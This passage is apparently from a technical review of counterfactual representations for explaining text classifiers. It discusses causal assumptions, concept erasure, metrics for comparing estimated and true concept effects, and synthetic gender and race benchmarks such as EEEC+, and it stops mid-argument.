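Because a CFR is a list of numbers, no one can read it to see whether it makes sense. Lemberger and Saillenfest did a rough check with single words. They switched a word's gender in the embedding space and looked up the nearest other word in a vocabulary of 150,000. "Bridesmaids" became "groomsmen", and the tennis player "Federer" became "Sharapova", which changes the gender and keeps the sport. But "feminist" became "Marxist", which is still political but doesn't obviously change the gender. They chose the words for their intuitive gender associations, so the examples illustrate what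 the edit does but don't show how often it succeeds.

### The argument that this is a Pearl counterfactual

Lemberger and Saillenfest argue that the CFR is the expected value of a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. They write down a structural causal model of the representation, which in slightly simplified notation is

X⊥ = μ + S⊥U⊥

X∥ = W(Z)X⊥ + b(Z) + S(Z)U_Z

output = f(X⊥, X∥)

The U's are independent noise terms with mean zero, and the matrices S⊥ and S(Z) set how widely the representations spread. Each value of the concept has its own noise term, U₁ for texts with Z = 1 and U₀ for texts with Z = 0.

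Pearl's three steps can be applied to the text at (2, 1.7). Abduction recovers U⊥ from x⊥ = 2, and U₁ from the text's position 0.3 above its group's line, which predicts 1.4. It gives no information about U₀, which played no part in producing this text. Action sets Z to 0. Prediction keeps x⊥ = 2 and computes X∥ = −0.6 + S(0)U₀. Since U₀ has mean zero, the expected value is −0.6, the same as the regression gives.

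The derivation is correct for this causal model, so the argument depends on whether the model describes real texts. The model assumes that the representations within each group follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes the expected value of X∥ a linear function of X⊥. Without this assumption, the regression still gives the best linear prediction, but that may differ from the expected value.

The model also assumes that the concept has no influence on X⊥, but the split guarantees only that X⊥ has the same average in every group. If its whole distribution were the same, no classifier could recover the concept from it, so the 85.0% accuracy after INLP suggests that the assumption is unrealistic. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, acknowledge that nonlinear predictors can recover a concept after linear erasure. When they also removed nonlinear information from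 BERT's representations of biographies, the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance. However, they kept only 150 dimensions, and the accuracy of predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

The effect of the leftover information depends on the model being explained. Lemberger and Saillenfest explain the predictions of logistic regressions, which compute linear scores from the representation and so cannot use nonlinear traces of the concept. In a deep network edited at a middle layer, the later layers could detect both the old value in x⊥ and the new one in x∥, a contradiction that may not occur in the representation of any real text.

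Even for a linear model, editing a particular text can change x⊥. Replacing a man's name with a woman's, for example, may move the representation in many directions. These movements can average out over a population but still alter the output on each text. In a balanced synthetic test by Lemberger and Saillenfest, the average magnitude of gender's effect was 0.013 when estimated with CFRs and 0.159 with the true counterfactuals.

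Confounding is perhaps the most serious problem. In the causal model, nothing influences both the concept and the rest of the text. If bad management worsens both service and food, the difference between the two groups' averages reflects food as well as service. Suppose the averages are (1, 0.5) for positive service and (−1, −0.5) for negative service, where the first number represents service and the second food. The difference is (2, 1), so any edit to x∥ that changes the service number by 2 also changes the food number by 1. A classifier that responds only to food would then appear to respond to service.

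The regression doesn't correct for this. x⊥ has the same average in both groups, and a least-squares line passes through the averages of the data it was fitted to. The CFRs of all Z = 1 texts therefore have the same average as the representations of the real Z = 0 texts, ignoring the small penalty on weights. For any linear score, the estimated average effect is then the difference between the two groups' average scores, which a researcher could get by running the model on both groups without editing anything. This estimate has the same bias as any unadjusted comparison, so the CFR can add information only about individual texts.

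### The text's own deviation

The edit discards part of that individual information. The example text lay 0.3 above the line for its group, but its CFR lies exactly on the line for the other group. Another text with x⊥ = 2 and x∥ = 1.1, 0.3 below its group's line, would get the same CFR.

The deviation may reflect something about the writer or the occasion that would have been the same with another concept value. For the job applicant from the first section, carrying over the noise gave an effect of +0.12, and comparing her with the average man gave −0.03. With a separate noise term for each gender, the effect would again be −0.03, because her experience as a woman would give no information about the experience she would have had as a man. The problem is milder for a CFR, because x⊥ contains most of the representation and preserves much of what is particular to the text. Only the part of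 x∥ that cannot be predicted from x⊥ is lost.

Lemberger and Saillenfest chose a separate noise term for each concept value because a single shared term would make each representation determine its counterfactual exactly. They see nothing in how texts are produced that would justify such a geometric relationship between the two. This is a fair objection to assuming that the deviation carries over perfectly, but assuming that the noise terms are completely independent is just as specific, and it seems less plausible if a writer's habits would stay the same when the concept changes.

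The cases between these extremes can be described by a correlation ρ between U₁ and U₀. If the deviations in both groups have the same spread, the expected new value of x∥ in the example is −0.6 + 0.3ρ. Two other published edits correspond to the extreme values of ρ here. Singh and colleagues prove that the smallest edit that gives one group the average of another adds the difference between the two averages to every representation, which preserves the deviation (ρ = 1). In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) derive LEACE-Switch, which reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept instead of setting it to zero. It moves a representation twice as far as LEACE does, so a deviation of +0.3 becomes −0.3 (ρ = −1).

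| Edit | New x∥ | Output | Deviation from the line | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual representation | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the difference in averages | −0.3 | 0.43 | +0.3 | 1 |
| LEACE-Switch | −0.9 | 0.29 | −0.3 | −1 |

LEACE-Switch matches ρ = −1 only when the groups are the same size, because otherwise reflecting one group's average through the overall average doesn't produce the other group's average. Singh and colleagues also derive MiMiC, an edit for groups that differ in spread, which rescales deviations from the group's average to match the target group's spread.

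Observed texts can't determine ρ. Each text has one concept value, so we observe only U₁ or U₀ for it, and every ρ between −1 and 1 implies the same distribution of texts. Experiments can't determine ρ either, because they cannot both treat and not treat the same person, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) observe in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows more generally that one can replace a causal model's assumptions about counterfactuals without changing anything it implies about interventions. Only if we already accept human edits as true counterfactuals can we use pairs of originals and edits to measure how far a deviation carries over.

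The choice affects the estimates for single texts. If the deviation carries over fully, changing Z from 1 to 0 lowers x∥ by 2 for both texts with x⊥ = 2. The CFRs instead give a drop of 2.3 for the text that started at 1.7 and a drop of 1.7 for the one that started at 1.1. A researcher might conclude that the model treats the first text worse, but the difference comes entirely from discarding the deviations.

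These errors cancel in the signed average of a linear score but accumulate in an average of magnitudes, the measure Lemberger and Saillenfest report for their synthetic data. If the lines for the two groups were only 0.1 apart and the deviations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average magnitude of the change in x∥ would be 0.1 with the deviations preserved and about 0.25 with CFRs.

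A nonlinear output introduces another error, even if separate noise terms are the right assumption. The individual effect defined earlier averages the model's outputs over the possible counterfactuals, whereas a CFR averages the representations and then computes one output. Suppose that texts with Z = 0 and x⊥ = 2 lie 1 above or 1 below their line with equal probability. The logistic outputs are 0.60 and 0.17, which average 0.38, but the output at the average representation is 0.35. Lemberger and Saillenfest also tried drawing the unknown noise at random, which should address this error, but found no significant improvement on their synthetic data.

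Without any true counterfactual, it is still possible to measure how much the lost deviation matters for a given model. By Pearl's definition, setting a concept to the value it already has must leave the text unchanged. The regression formula fails this condition. In the example text, Z is already 1, but setting it to 1 gives (2, 1.4) instead of (2, 1.7) and an output of 0.80 instead of 0.85. Researchers can calculate this gap for every text. Using the reconstructed point as the baseline, instead of the original, removes the deviation from both sides of the comparison. In the example, x∥ then falls from 1.4 to −0.6, the same drop of 2 as when the deviation is preserved.

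## Measures that compare estimated effects with true ones

If a dataset includes true counterfactuals, the explained model gives three outputs for each text: o on the original, t on the true counterfactual and a on the approximate one. The true effect is t − o and the estimated effect is a − o. Researchers measure the agreement between the two in several ways, and the same estimates can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

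### Agreement between outputs

The simplest measure compares predicted classes:

share of identical predictions = (texts where t and a give the same class) / (all texts)

One measure is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same class on the approximate counterfactual as on the true one. It counts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for a class as agreement, and 0.49 and 0.51 as disagreement. It can also be high for a method that returns the original text unchanged. If changing an applicant's gender alters the predicted class on 5% of applications, such a method gets a share of 95%.

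The total variation distance takes the class probabilities into account. For two probability distributions p and q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

If the true counterfactual gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the approximate one gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the distance is ½ · (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. The average distance over texts ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1.

This average also needs to be compared with the average for a method that does nothing, whose distance on each text is the size of the true effect. Lemberger and Saillenfest tested CFRs with a classifier that predicts a person's mood. In their balanced gender test, the average distance between the outputs on CFRs and on true counterfactuals was 0.158. They describe the two sets of predictions as very similar, but the true effects averaged 0.159, so leaving every representation unedited would have scored about the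 same.

Lemberger and Saillenfest also use total variation to measure the effects themselves, as TV(t, o) and TV(a, o). These values are never negative, so they don't show the direction of the effect. Suppose the true counterfactual raises the probability of joy by 0.2 and lowers that of sadness by 0.2, while the approximate counterfactual does the reverse. Both effects equal 0.2, so comparing them shows perfect agreement. This is a serious limitation in bias audits, because auditors usually need to establish which group the model favours.

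### Averages, correlation and slope

Signed effects on a single score keep the direction. Let d be the true effect on a text and e the estimated effect. Common summaries are

difference of averages = mean(e) − mean(d)

correlation = Cov(d, e) / (SD(d) · SD(e))

slope = Cov(d, e) / Var(d)

intercept = mean(e) − slope · mean(d)

The slope and intercept describe the line that best predicts the estimated effect from the true one. Perfect estimates have a correlation and slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Suppose the true effects on four texts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. Four sets of estimates compare with them as follows:

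| Estimates | Average | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first set of estimates correlates perfectly with the true effects but doubles each one. The second has the right average but assigns the largest effect to the text whose true effect is smallest. The third has the right slope but is 0.2 too high for every text, which shows only in the intercept and the averages. The constant estimate has the smallest error, although it is the same for every text. A method meant to explain individual outputs should therefore at least beat the constant.

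Correlation also depends on how much the true effects vary. Suppose the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected correlation is about 0.75 for the four true effects above. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.02, equally accurate estimates would have a correlation of about 0.20. So a low correlation may just mean that the concept affects all texts in much the same way.

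When effects barely vary, the correlation can come entirely from errors. In simulations reported in *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models*, every simulated person had the same true difference between an easy and a hard task in each of two model parameters. The estimated differences in the two parameters still correlated at −0.71, because the errors in estimating them were related.

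### Effect error under three distances

A classifier with several classes produces a vector of effects, one number for each class. Abraham and colleagues average a distance between the true vector d and the estimated vector e over all texts, and call the result the ICaCE-Error. They use three distances:

cosine distance = 1 − (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

L2 distance = ‖d − e‖

norm difference = | ‖d‖ − ‖e‖ |

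Cosine distance depends only on direction, norm difference only on magnitude, and L2 distance on both. If the true effect on three classes is (−0.2, 0, 0.2), they work out as follows:

| Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (0.2, 0, −0.2) | 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Norm difference gives a perfect score to an estimate that has the right size but the opposite direction. L2 distance gives the same score to an estimate of twice the true effect as to an estimate of no effect. The L2 distance between the true and estimated effects equals the distance between t and a, the outputs on the true and approximate counterfactuals, because the original output o cancels in (t − o) − (a − o).

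With two classes, every effect has the form (δ, −δ), so the cosine distance between the estimated and true effects is 0 if the estimate has the right sign and 2 if it has the wrong one. The average distance is therefore twice the share of texts for which the estimate has the wrong sign. A wrong sign counts as much for an effect of 0.001 as for an effect of 0.5.

The choice of distance can change which method looks best. Abraham and colleagues report these errors for a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative:

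| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CONEXP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| S-learner | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

CONEXP subtracts the average output on reviews with the old concept value from the average on reviews with the new one, so it gives every review the same estimate. It has the lowest cosine distance in the table and the highest L2 distance. Approx, which matches reviews on their concept labels, has by far the lowest L2 distance but often gets the direction of the effect wrong. This is probably because a confident two-class model gives nearly the same output before and after many edits, so tiny differences determine the sign of the effect.

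TCAV does no better than random vectors on cosine distance, but it matches the S-learner on L2 distance. Estimates close to zero would produce this pattern, because their L2 distance and norm difference both equal the size of the true effect. If so, the S-learner does no better on L2 distance than estimating zero every time.

Measures disagree in a similar way in research on gene perturbations, which studies how cells respond when a gene is altered. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) found that weak perturbations were harder to predict than strong ones when judged by the correlation between predicted and actual changes, but easier when judged by squared or absolute error. For texts, the effect of a concept with little influence could likewise seem easy to estimate when judged by L2 distance but hard when judged by cosine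 distance.

*Diversity by Design* (2025) explains that predicting the same change for every perturbation can score well on correlation because most perturbed cells differ from the control cells in similar ways. It suggests using all perturbed cells as the reference instead of the control cells. The equivalent for texts would be to subtract the average true effect from the estimated and true effect vectors before computing the cosine distance, which would test whether a method can tell texts apart.

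Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances. In the first table of vectors, this mean is 0.19 for the doubled effect and 0.86 for the reversed one. Cosine distance can reach 2, while the L2 distance between two probability distributions can't exceed 1.41 and is usually much smaller, so direction tends to affect the mean most. A reader also can't convert the mean into a typical error in the model's score.

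Abraham and colleagues also define an error for the average effect, but they evaluate only individual effects because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a certain output for an actual input. With L2 distance, the error of the average cannot exceed the average of the individual errors, so accurate individual estimates guarantee an accurate average. An average can still be accurate when the individual estimates are wrong. In the four-text example, the reversed estimates have an average error of 0 but a mean absolute error of 0.20.

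### Order-faithfulness

Some explanation methods produce importance scores on an arbitrary scale, which makes their distance from the true effects meaningless. Toker and colleagues therefore turn order-faithfulness into a score that uses only the ranking. They take two concept changes on the same text, with true effects d₁ and d₂ and estimates e₁ and e₂, and compute

order-faithfulness = share of classes where sign(d₁ − d₂) = sign(e₁ − e₂)

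They then average over texts and pairs of changes. Random guessing gives about 0.5. If the effects of four concept changes on one job application's score were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the doubled estimates would get 1 and the reversed estimates would get 0.

Putting effects of 0.200 and 0.201 in the wrong order lowers the score as much as doing so with 0.01 and 0.50, so a low score may come mostly from near ties. The ranking also uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the model's output by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.01, even though the first effect is much larger.

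Toker and colleagues use a separate global score for rankings of whole concepts. For each change to a concept, they average the effects over texts and add up the absolute values over the classes. They then average these sums over the concept's possible changes and compare the ranking based on estimated effects with the one based on true effects. This solves the problem with signs, except where opposite effects on different texts cancel. A method can therefore rank concepts correctly for the population but incorrectly for many individual texts, or the reverse.

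### The shared baseline

The true and estimated effects both subtract the same number, the output on the original text. This makes them correlate even if the approximate counterfactual is worthless. Suppose that o, t and a vary independently across texts with the same variance σ², as they might if every text in the comparison were chosen at random. Then

Cov(t − o, a − o) = Cov(t, a) − Cov(t, o) − Cov(o, a) + Var(o) = σ²

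Var(t − o) = Var(a − o) = 2σ²

correlation = σ² / 2σ² = 0.5

If the original is a five-star review, almost any other review will have a lower rating, so both effects will be negative. For a one-star review, both will be positive.

This problem is old. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, recounts that the statistician Karl Pearson described a similar one in 1897: if x, y and z are unrelated and equally variable relative to their means, the ratios x/z and y/z correlate at about 0.5. For differences, Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, give the general formula for independent variables, which in the present notation is

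correlation = Var(o) / √[(Var(t) + Var(o)) · (Var(a) + Var(o))]

Their simulations also produced a correlation of about 0.5 when the variances were equal. Larger samples only made the misleading value more precise, and rank correlations didn't remove the problem. In real gene-activity data processed with one standard method, subtracting one randomly chosen gene's values from those of the others raised the average correlation between genes from 0.01 to 0.58.

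Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. According to *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, the comparisons correlate at 1/(1 + k) if the control group is k times as large as each treatment group. Enlarging the control group lowers the correlation because it reduces the chance variation in the control average. This remedy isn't available for texts, because the variation in o reflects real differences between the originals.

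In practice, a true counterfactual resembles its original, so t and o are not independent. If they correlate at ρ while a still comes from an unrelated text, the covariance above becomes σ²(1 − ρ) and the variance of the true effect becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). The correlation between the effects is then √(1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.25 when ρ is 0.75. The slope is 0.5 for any ρ below 1. Since unrelated texts can produce a slope of 0.5, that slope does not show that a method captures half of each effect.

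Tu likewise argues that zero is the wrong benchmark for a correlation between variables that share a term. In data on 47 dental lesions, the initial depth of the gum pocket correlated at 0.354 with the percentage by which surgery reduced it. If the percentage reduction did not depend on depth, the expected correlation was 0.63. The data therefore suggested that deeper pockets improved less, although the positive correlation seemed to show the opposite.

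Total variation effects also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. If the three outputs are independent and normally distributed with equal means and variances, the absolute differences |t − o| and |a − o| still correlate at about 0.22. This matters for the correlations that Lemberger and Saillenfest report within subsets of their texts, because those correlations use unsigned effects.

Cosine distance has the same problem. If o, t and a are three independent draws from the same distribution, o is the highest or lowest of the three two-thirds of the time, and the true and estimated effects then have the same sign. With two classes, this gives an average cosine distance of 0.67. The random baseline of Abraham and colleagues instead subtracts two random vectors, which share nothing with the true effect. It scores about 1, which is too easy to beat for any method that subtracts the original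 output.

Correlating t and a directly avoids the shared term but favours methods that change too little, since returning the original text unchanged would give a correlation of ρ, which may be high. A partial correlation, which first removes whatever o predicts linearly from both t and a, avoids both problems. In the simulations by Fukutani and colleagues, it brought the false correlation back to about zero. Another option is to report each method's score alongside the scores of an unrelated text and the unedited original. L2 distance and order-faithfulness don't have the shared-baseline problem, since o cancels in both.

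### Noise in the reference effects

The reference effects can also contain errors. A human editor writes only one of many possible counterfactuals, and another editor's version would give a somewhat different output. If the reference effect is d + η, where η is independent noise with mean zero, the slope shrinks:

observed slope = true slope · Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(η))

The true effects 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.0125. Suppose the estimates are perfect, but the reference for each text is too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability, which adds a variance of 0.01. In a large sample, the slope would be 0.56 instead of 1, the intercept 0.11 instead of 0, and the correlation 0.75 instead of 1. The difference of averages would still be zero. The slope for perfect estimates could therefore be close to the 0.5 that unrelated texts produce.

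Predicting the reference effect from the estimate, instead of the other way round, keeps noise in the reference from flattening the slope, though noise in the estimates then flattens it. This regression is also useful in practice because it predicts how large the true effect is likely to be, given the estimate.

Researchers can estimate the noise variance, Var(η), by having two people edit each text with the same goal, running the explained model on both edits, and taking half the average squared difference between its outputs. Abraham and colleagues collected 176 double edits that make this possible for any model that rates restaurant reviews. Averaging the outputs on K independent edits divides the noise variance by K. Toker and colleagues mention averaging over several generated counterfactuals as an alternative to removing randomness from the language model.

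### Choosing a measure

Someone auditing a single decision needs to know how far the estimate could be from the true effect on that text. The most useful measure is the signed error in the units of the model's score, and its spread matters more than its average. If the error exceeds 0.1 on a tenth of similar applications, an estimated gender effect of 0.03 is weak evidence that gender affected this applicant's score. If the score has a cutoff, the auditor should also check how many of the decisions that flip under the true counterfactual also flip under the approximate one, and how many flip only under the approximate one. When few decisions flip, the two counterfactuals can give the same decision on most texts despite these errors.

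Order-faithfulness suits a developer who wants to know which of several concepts to investigate first. The score stays the same if an estimation method doubles every effect or makes the same error for all concepts. It helps to report the score separately for pairs of concepts whose true effects differ by a meaningful amount. If the developer cares about influence in either direction, the ranking should use the average size of the effects on individual texts.

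For a population effect, such as how much higher a hiring model scores men on average, the relevant measure is the average estimated effect minus the average true effect, with a confidence interval. Individual errors are harmless if they cancel out, so even the reversed estimates in the four-text example would give the right answer. But those estimates would be wrong for engineering and nursing jobs separately, so the averages need to agree within every group for which a report states an effect.

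## Tests on synthetic data with exact counterfactuals

All of these measures need a true counterfactual for every text in the test, and the easiest way to get one is to generate the texts with a program. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a template with slots for a name, an emotion and a place produces "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym." Changing only the name to a man's, with the pronoun to match, gives "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym." The abduction step is trivial because the program records every random choice it makes. The same method works for images. If a program pastes a dog onto a photograph of a bathroom, the photograph without the dog is the true counterfactual. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to text from a language model by inferring the random numbers behind the model's word choices and reusing them after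 an intervention on the model.

When the program rewrites the sentence about Sara to be about a man, the template doesn't determine whether he is called Dan or Hugh, so the program has to draw a name. If the explained model responds differently to the two names, the reference effect depends partly on that draw.

### Early tests on images

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used generated images to test whether a generative model could stand in for the program. The model's encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code, a class label and a concept value into an image. They estimated effects in two ways. For the random-code estimate, they drew codes at random, decoded each one with both concept values, and averaged the differences in the classifier's outputs. For the encoded-image estimate, they encoded a real image, decoded it with the other concept value, and compared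 the classifier's outputs on the result and the original. Only the encoded-image estimate gives an effect for a particular image.

The table shows results for two datasets. In one, the classifier distinguishes horizontal from vertical bars and the concept is the colour red. In the other, it distinguishes bathrooms from showers and the concept is a pasted object. The percentages are the share of each class's training images that contain the concept.

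| Images | Share with the concept | True effect | Random codes | Encoded images | Difference of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

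The random-code estimate is within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. Comparing the average outputs for images with and without the concept always overestimates the effect, because the concept correlates with the class. The encoded-image estimate is about half the true effect when the correlation is strongest, and it is near zero on the bars, where the true effect is 0.39. Perhaps the code retains some of the original colour, so the decoder doesn't fully change it. The encoded-image method could explain single images, unlike the random-code method, but it was less accurate even for averages.

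On coloured digits, both estimates came within 0.005 of the true effects, which were between 0.058 and 0.094. No program could produce exact counterfactuals for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues used another image generator, StarGAN, as the reference for changes in hair colour. The encoded-image estimates were close to the StarGAN estimates (0.513 against 0.523 in the most biased dataset), but two generators can agree because they produce similar errors.

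### The first template sentences

Feder and colleagues brought this kind of test to text in 2021 to evaluate CausaLM, which retrains an encoder to remove a concept from its representations. They built the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), which contains 33,738 short texts about a person's mood. It expands an older corpus from 11 templates to 42 and adds neutral sentences, because a classifier trained on the original texts could memorise the emotion words. They changed the name and pronouns to change gender, but only the name to change race, for example from Sara to Nia. In both cases they drew the new name at random from a list.

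They also varied how strongly gender correlated with mood in the training data. In the balanced version, they assigned names at random. In the most biased version, women appeared in 90% of the joyful texts and 10% of the others. They made corresponding versions for race. A separate test used product and film reviews, from which they deleted every adjective, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table." The effects below are sums of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, averaged over texts. INLP is the method that erases a concept by repeated projection.

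| Concept | Training data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Biased | 0.634 | 0.603 | not tested |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

The results for adjectives are the clearest evidence for CausaLM, because the reference removes the concept, as CausaLM tries to do. For gender and race, the reference switches the value while CausaLM erases it. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but point out that the estimates are still close. The largest error is 0.039, which is small compared with an effect of 0.345 but not with one of 0.014. In the balanced data, CausaLM overestimates the effect of race more than threefold.

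CausaLM is likely to overestimate somewhat when the true effect is small. It compares two separately trained classifiers, whose outputs differ slightly for reasons unrelated to race, and because the effects are unsigned, these differences add up rather than cancel out. Feder and colleagues describe a suitable control, an encoder given the same additional training without the objective of forgetting a concept, but their tables of effects don't include it.

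The comparison with INLP is less informative than it looks. Feder and colleagues fed INLP's output to a logistic regression, whereas the original outputs came from a different classifier that used more of BERT's representation. Part of the 0.591 for race could therefore come from the difference between the two classifiers.

Feder and colleagues' other baseline is CONEXP, the difference between group averages. For adjectives in the balanced data, it gives 0.01 when the true effect is 0.397. They attribute such errors to the baseline's reliance on correlation, but CONEXP also averages before taking absolute values. Opposite changes in good and bad reviews can therefore cancel, so the estimate and the true effect would differ even without confounding.

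### The EEEC+ experiment

Lemberger and Saillenfest extended this dataset to test their counterfactual representations (CFRs), which replace the part of a text's representation that linearly predicts the concept. Their version, EEEC+, has 40,000 texts: 26,000 for training, 6,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. They had GPT-3.5 write the template sentences, checked them by hand, and kept 242 with slots and 102 neutral ones to combine with them. An adjective alone determines which of five moods a text expresses. Race has three values instead of two.

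One text reads "Heidi found her in an amazing situation," and its counterfactual has "Hugh" and "him" instead. The template presumably meant "herself", since the sentence as written suggests that Heidi found another woman. Such errors show how far the texts are from ordinary writing, but they don't make the counterfactual less exact, because both texts contain them.

The model being explained is a logistic regression that predicts the mood from BERT's representation of the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest did not train BERT itself on the task. They trained one classifier on balanced texts and another on biased ones, in which 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others are about women. For race, the same percentages are about Black Americans. They tested both classifiers on balanced texts.

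In the table, disagreement is the average total variation distance between the outputs on the CFR and on the true counterfactual. Each effect is the average distance between one of those outputs and the output on the original.

| Concept | Training data | Same predicted mood | Disagreement | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
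| Gender | Biased | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Balanced | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Biased | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

When the classifier has learned to use gender, the estimated average effect is 0.280 and the true effect is 0.225, an overestimate of about a quarter. For race, the overestimate is about a tenth. The estimates are still accurate enough to tell whether the biased classifier depends on these concepts.

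The results are much worse for single texts. In the biased data, the CFRs do worse than unedited representations, with a disagreement of 0.237 against 0.225 for gender and 0.228 against 0.192 for race.

The edit did change the concept. A linear gender classifier made the same prediction for the CFR and the true counterfactual on 94% to 95% of texts. This is expected, because the CFR is built to resemble texts with the new value along exactly the directions that a linear classifier can use. This agreement doesn't show that the edit left the mood unchanged.

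The bias in the training data may explain the overestimate. With five equally common moods, 16% of texts are joyful and about women, and another 16% are about women in other moods. Half of the texts about women are therefore joyful, compared with about 6% of those about men. If Lemberger and Saillenfest fitted the CFRs to these texts, the difference between the average text about women and the average text about men reflects joy as well as gender, so changing a text's gender also changes how joyful the classifier rates it. This is the confounding problem described earlier for service and food.

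### A new gender or a new name

In the balanced training data, mood is uncorrelated with gender, so gender would have done little to help the classifier predict mood. Yet changing the gender moved the classifier's output by 0.159 on average, while the effect estimated with the CFRs was 0.013. Either the CFRs missed a real effect of gender, or most of the 0.159 comes from something else that changed.

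The first name itself may affect the predicted mood, apart from the person's gender and race. Lemberger and Saillenfest took names from voter registrations in North Carolina. For each combination of race and gender, they found the 200 most over-represented names and kept the ten least common. Several of these rare names are also ordinary words, such as Queen, Princess, Misty and Penny. The version of BERT they used ignores capital letters, so it receives "Misty" and "misty" as the same word. A classifier built on a frozen BERT could easily predict different moods for Misty and Claire, although both names have the same gender and race in the dataset.

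The results for race support this explanation. Changing either the race or the gender replaces the name with a newly drawn one, and changing the gender also replaces the pronouns. The true effects in the balanced data are almost identical, at 0.161 and 0.159. We would have no particular reason to expect this if the model's output depended on race and gender as such.

Changing a name doesn't always have this large an effect. In the older dataset, replacing the name to change the race had an effect of 0.014 in the balanced data, or 0.007 when halved to match total variation. That dataset used common names and a different classifier, and either could explain the difference. Pronouns and the name's gender may have mattered more there, since changing gender had a halved effect of 0.043.

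Replacing one woman's name with another, such as Heidi with Claire, and measuring how much the output changes would settle the question. A change of around 0.15 would mean that the reference effect is mostly about names, and a change near zero would mean that the CFRs missed a real effect of gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest don't report this control, although their templates make it easy to run. They could also fill each template with all ten women's names and all ten men's names of the same race and compare the two average outputs. If differences between names were random and unrelated to gender, this would shrink the average effect from 0.159 to about 0.05 (dividing by √10), while a consistent effect of gender would remain.

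If names are the explanation, the CFR's estimate of 0.013 better reflects whether gender matters to this classifier than the "true" effect of 0.159, which is misleading. No method could predict the rest of the 0.159 from the original text, because the text doesn't indicate which name the program will draw next. The low estimate still shouldn't count as a success, because a method that never detected anything would also report a small effect here. Only the results on the biased data show that CFRs can detect a large effect.

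The names can't explain the overestimate in the biased data. The size of an average change is never greater than the average size of the individual changes, so averaging over names could lower the true effect of 0.225 but not raise it. If the true effect were lower, the estimate of 0.280 would be even further off.

It would also help to see what a CFR changes. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues convert edited representations back into text in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*. Applying their method to EEEC+ could show whether the edit brings in a typical man's name, changes the pronouns, or alters the mood.

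### Correlation within selected texts

Lemberger and Saillenfest suspected that a small fraction of badly estimated texts caused the overestimate in the biased data. To check this, they calculated the disagreement between the CFR and the true counterfactual for each text and sorted the texts from lowest to highest disagreement. They then formed increasingly large subsets by adding one text at a time in this order, and compared the estimated and true effects within each subset.

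For gender, the correlation stayed above 0.75 until the subset included 66% of the texts and above 0.5 until it included 91%. The slope of the regression line stayed close to 1, and the results for race were similar. Lemberger and Saillenfest write that this is "not by chance" and conclude that it builds confidence in CFRs as substitutes for true counterfactuals.

But the sorting itself produces much of this agreement. Total variation is a metric, so the direct distance between two outputs can't exceed the distance by way of a third. With o, t and a for the outputs on the original, the true counterfactual and the approximate one, this gives

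TV(t, o) ≤ TV(t, a) + TV(a, o)

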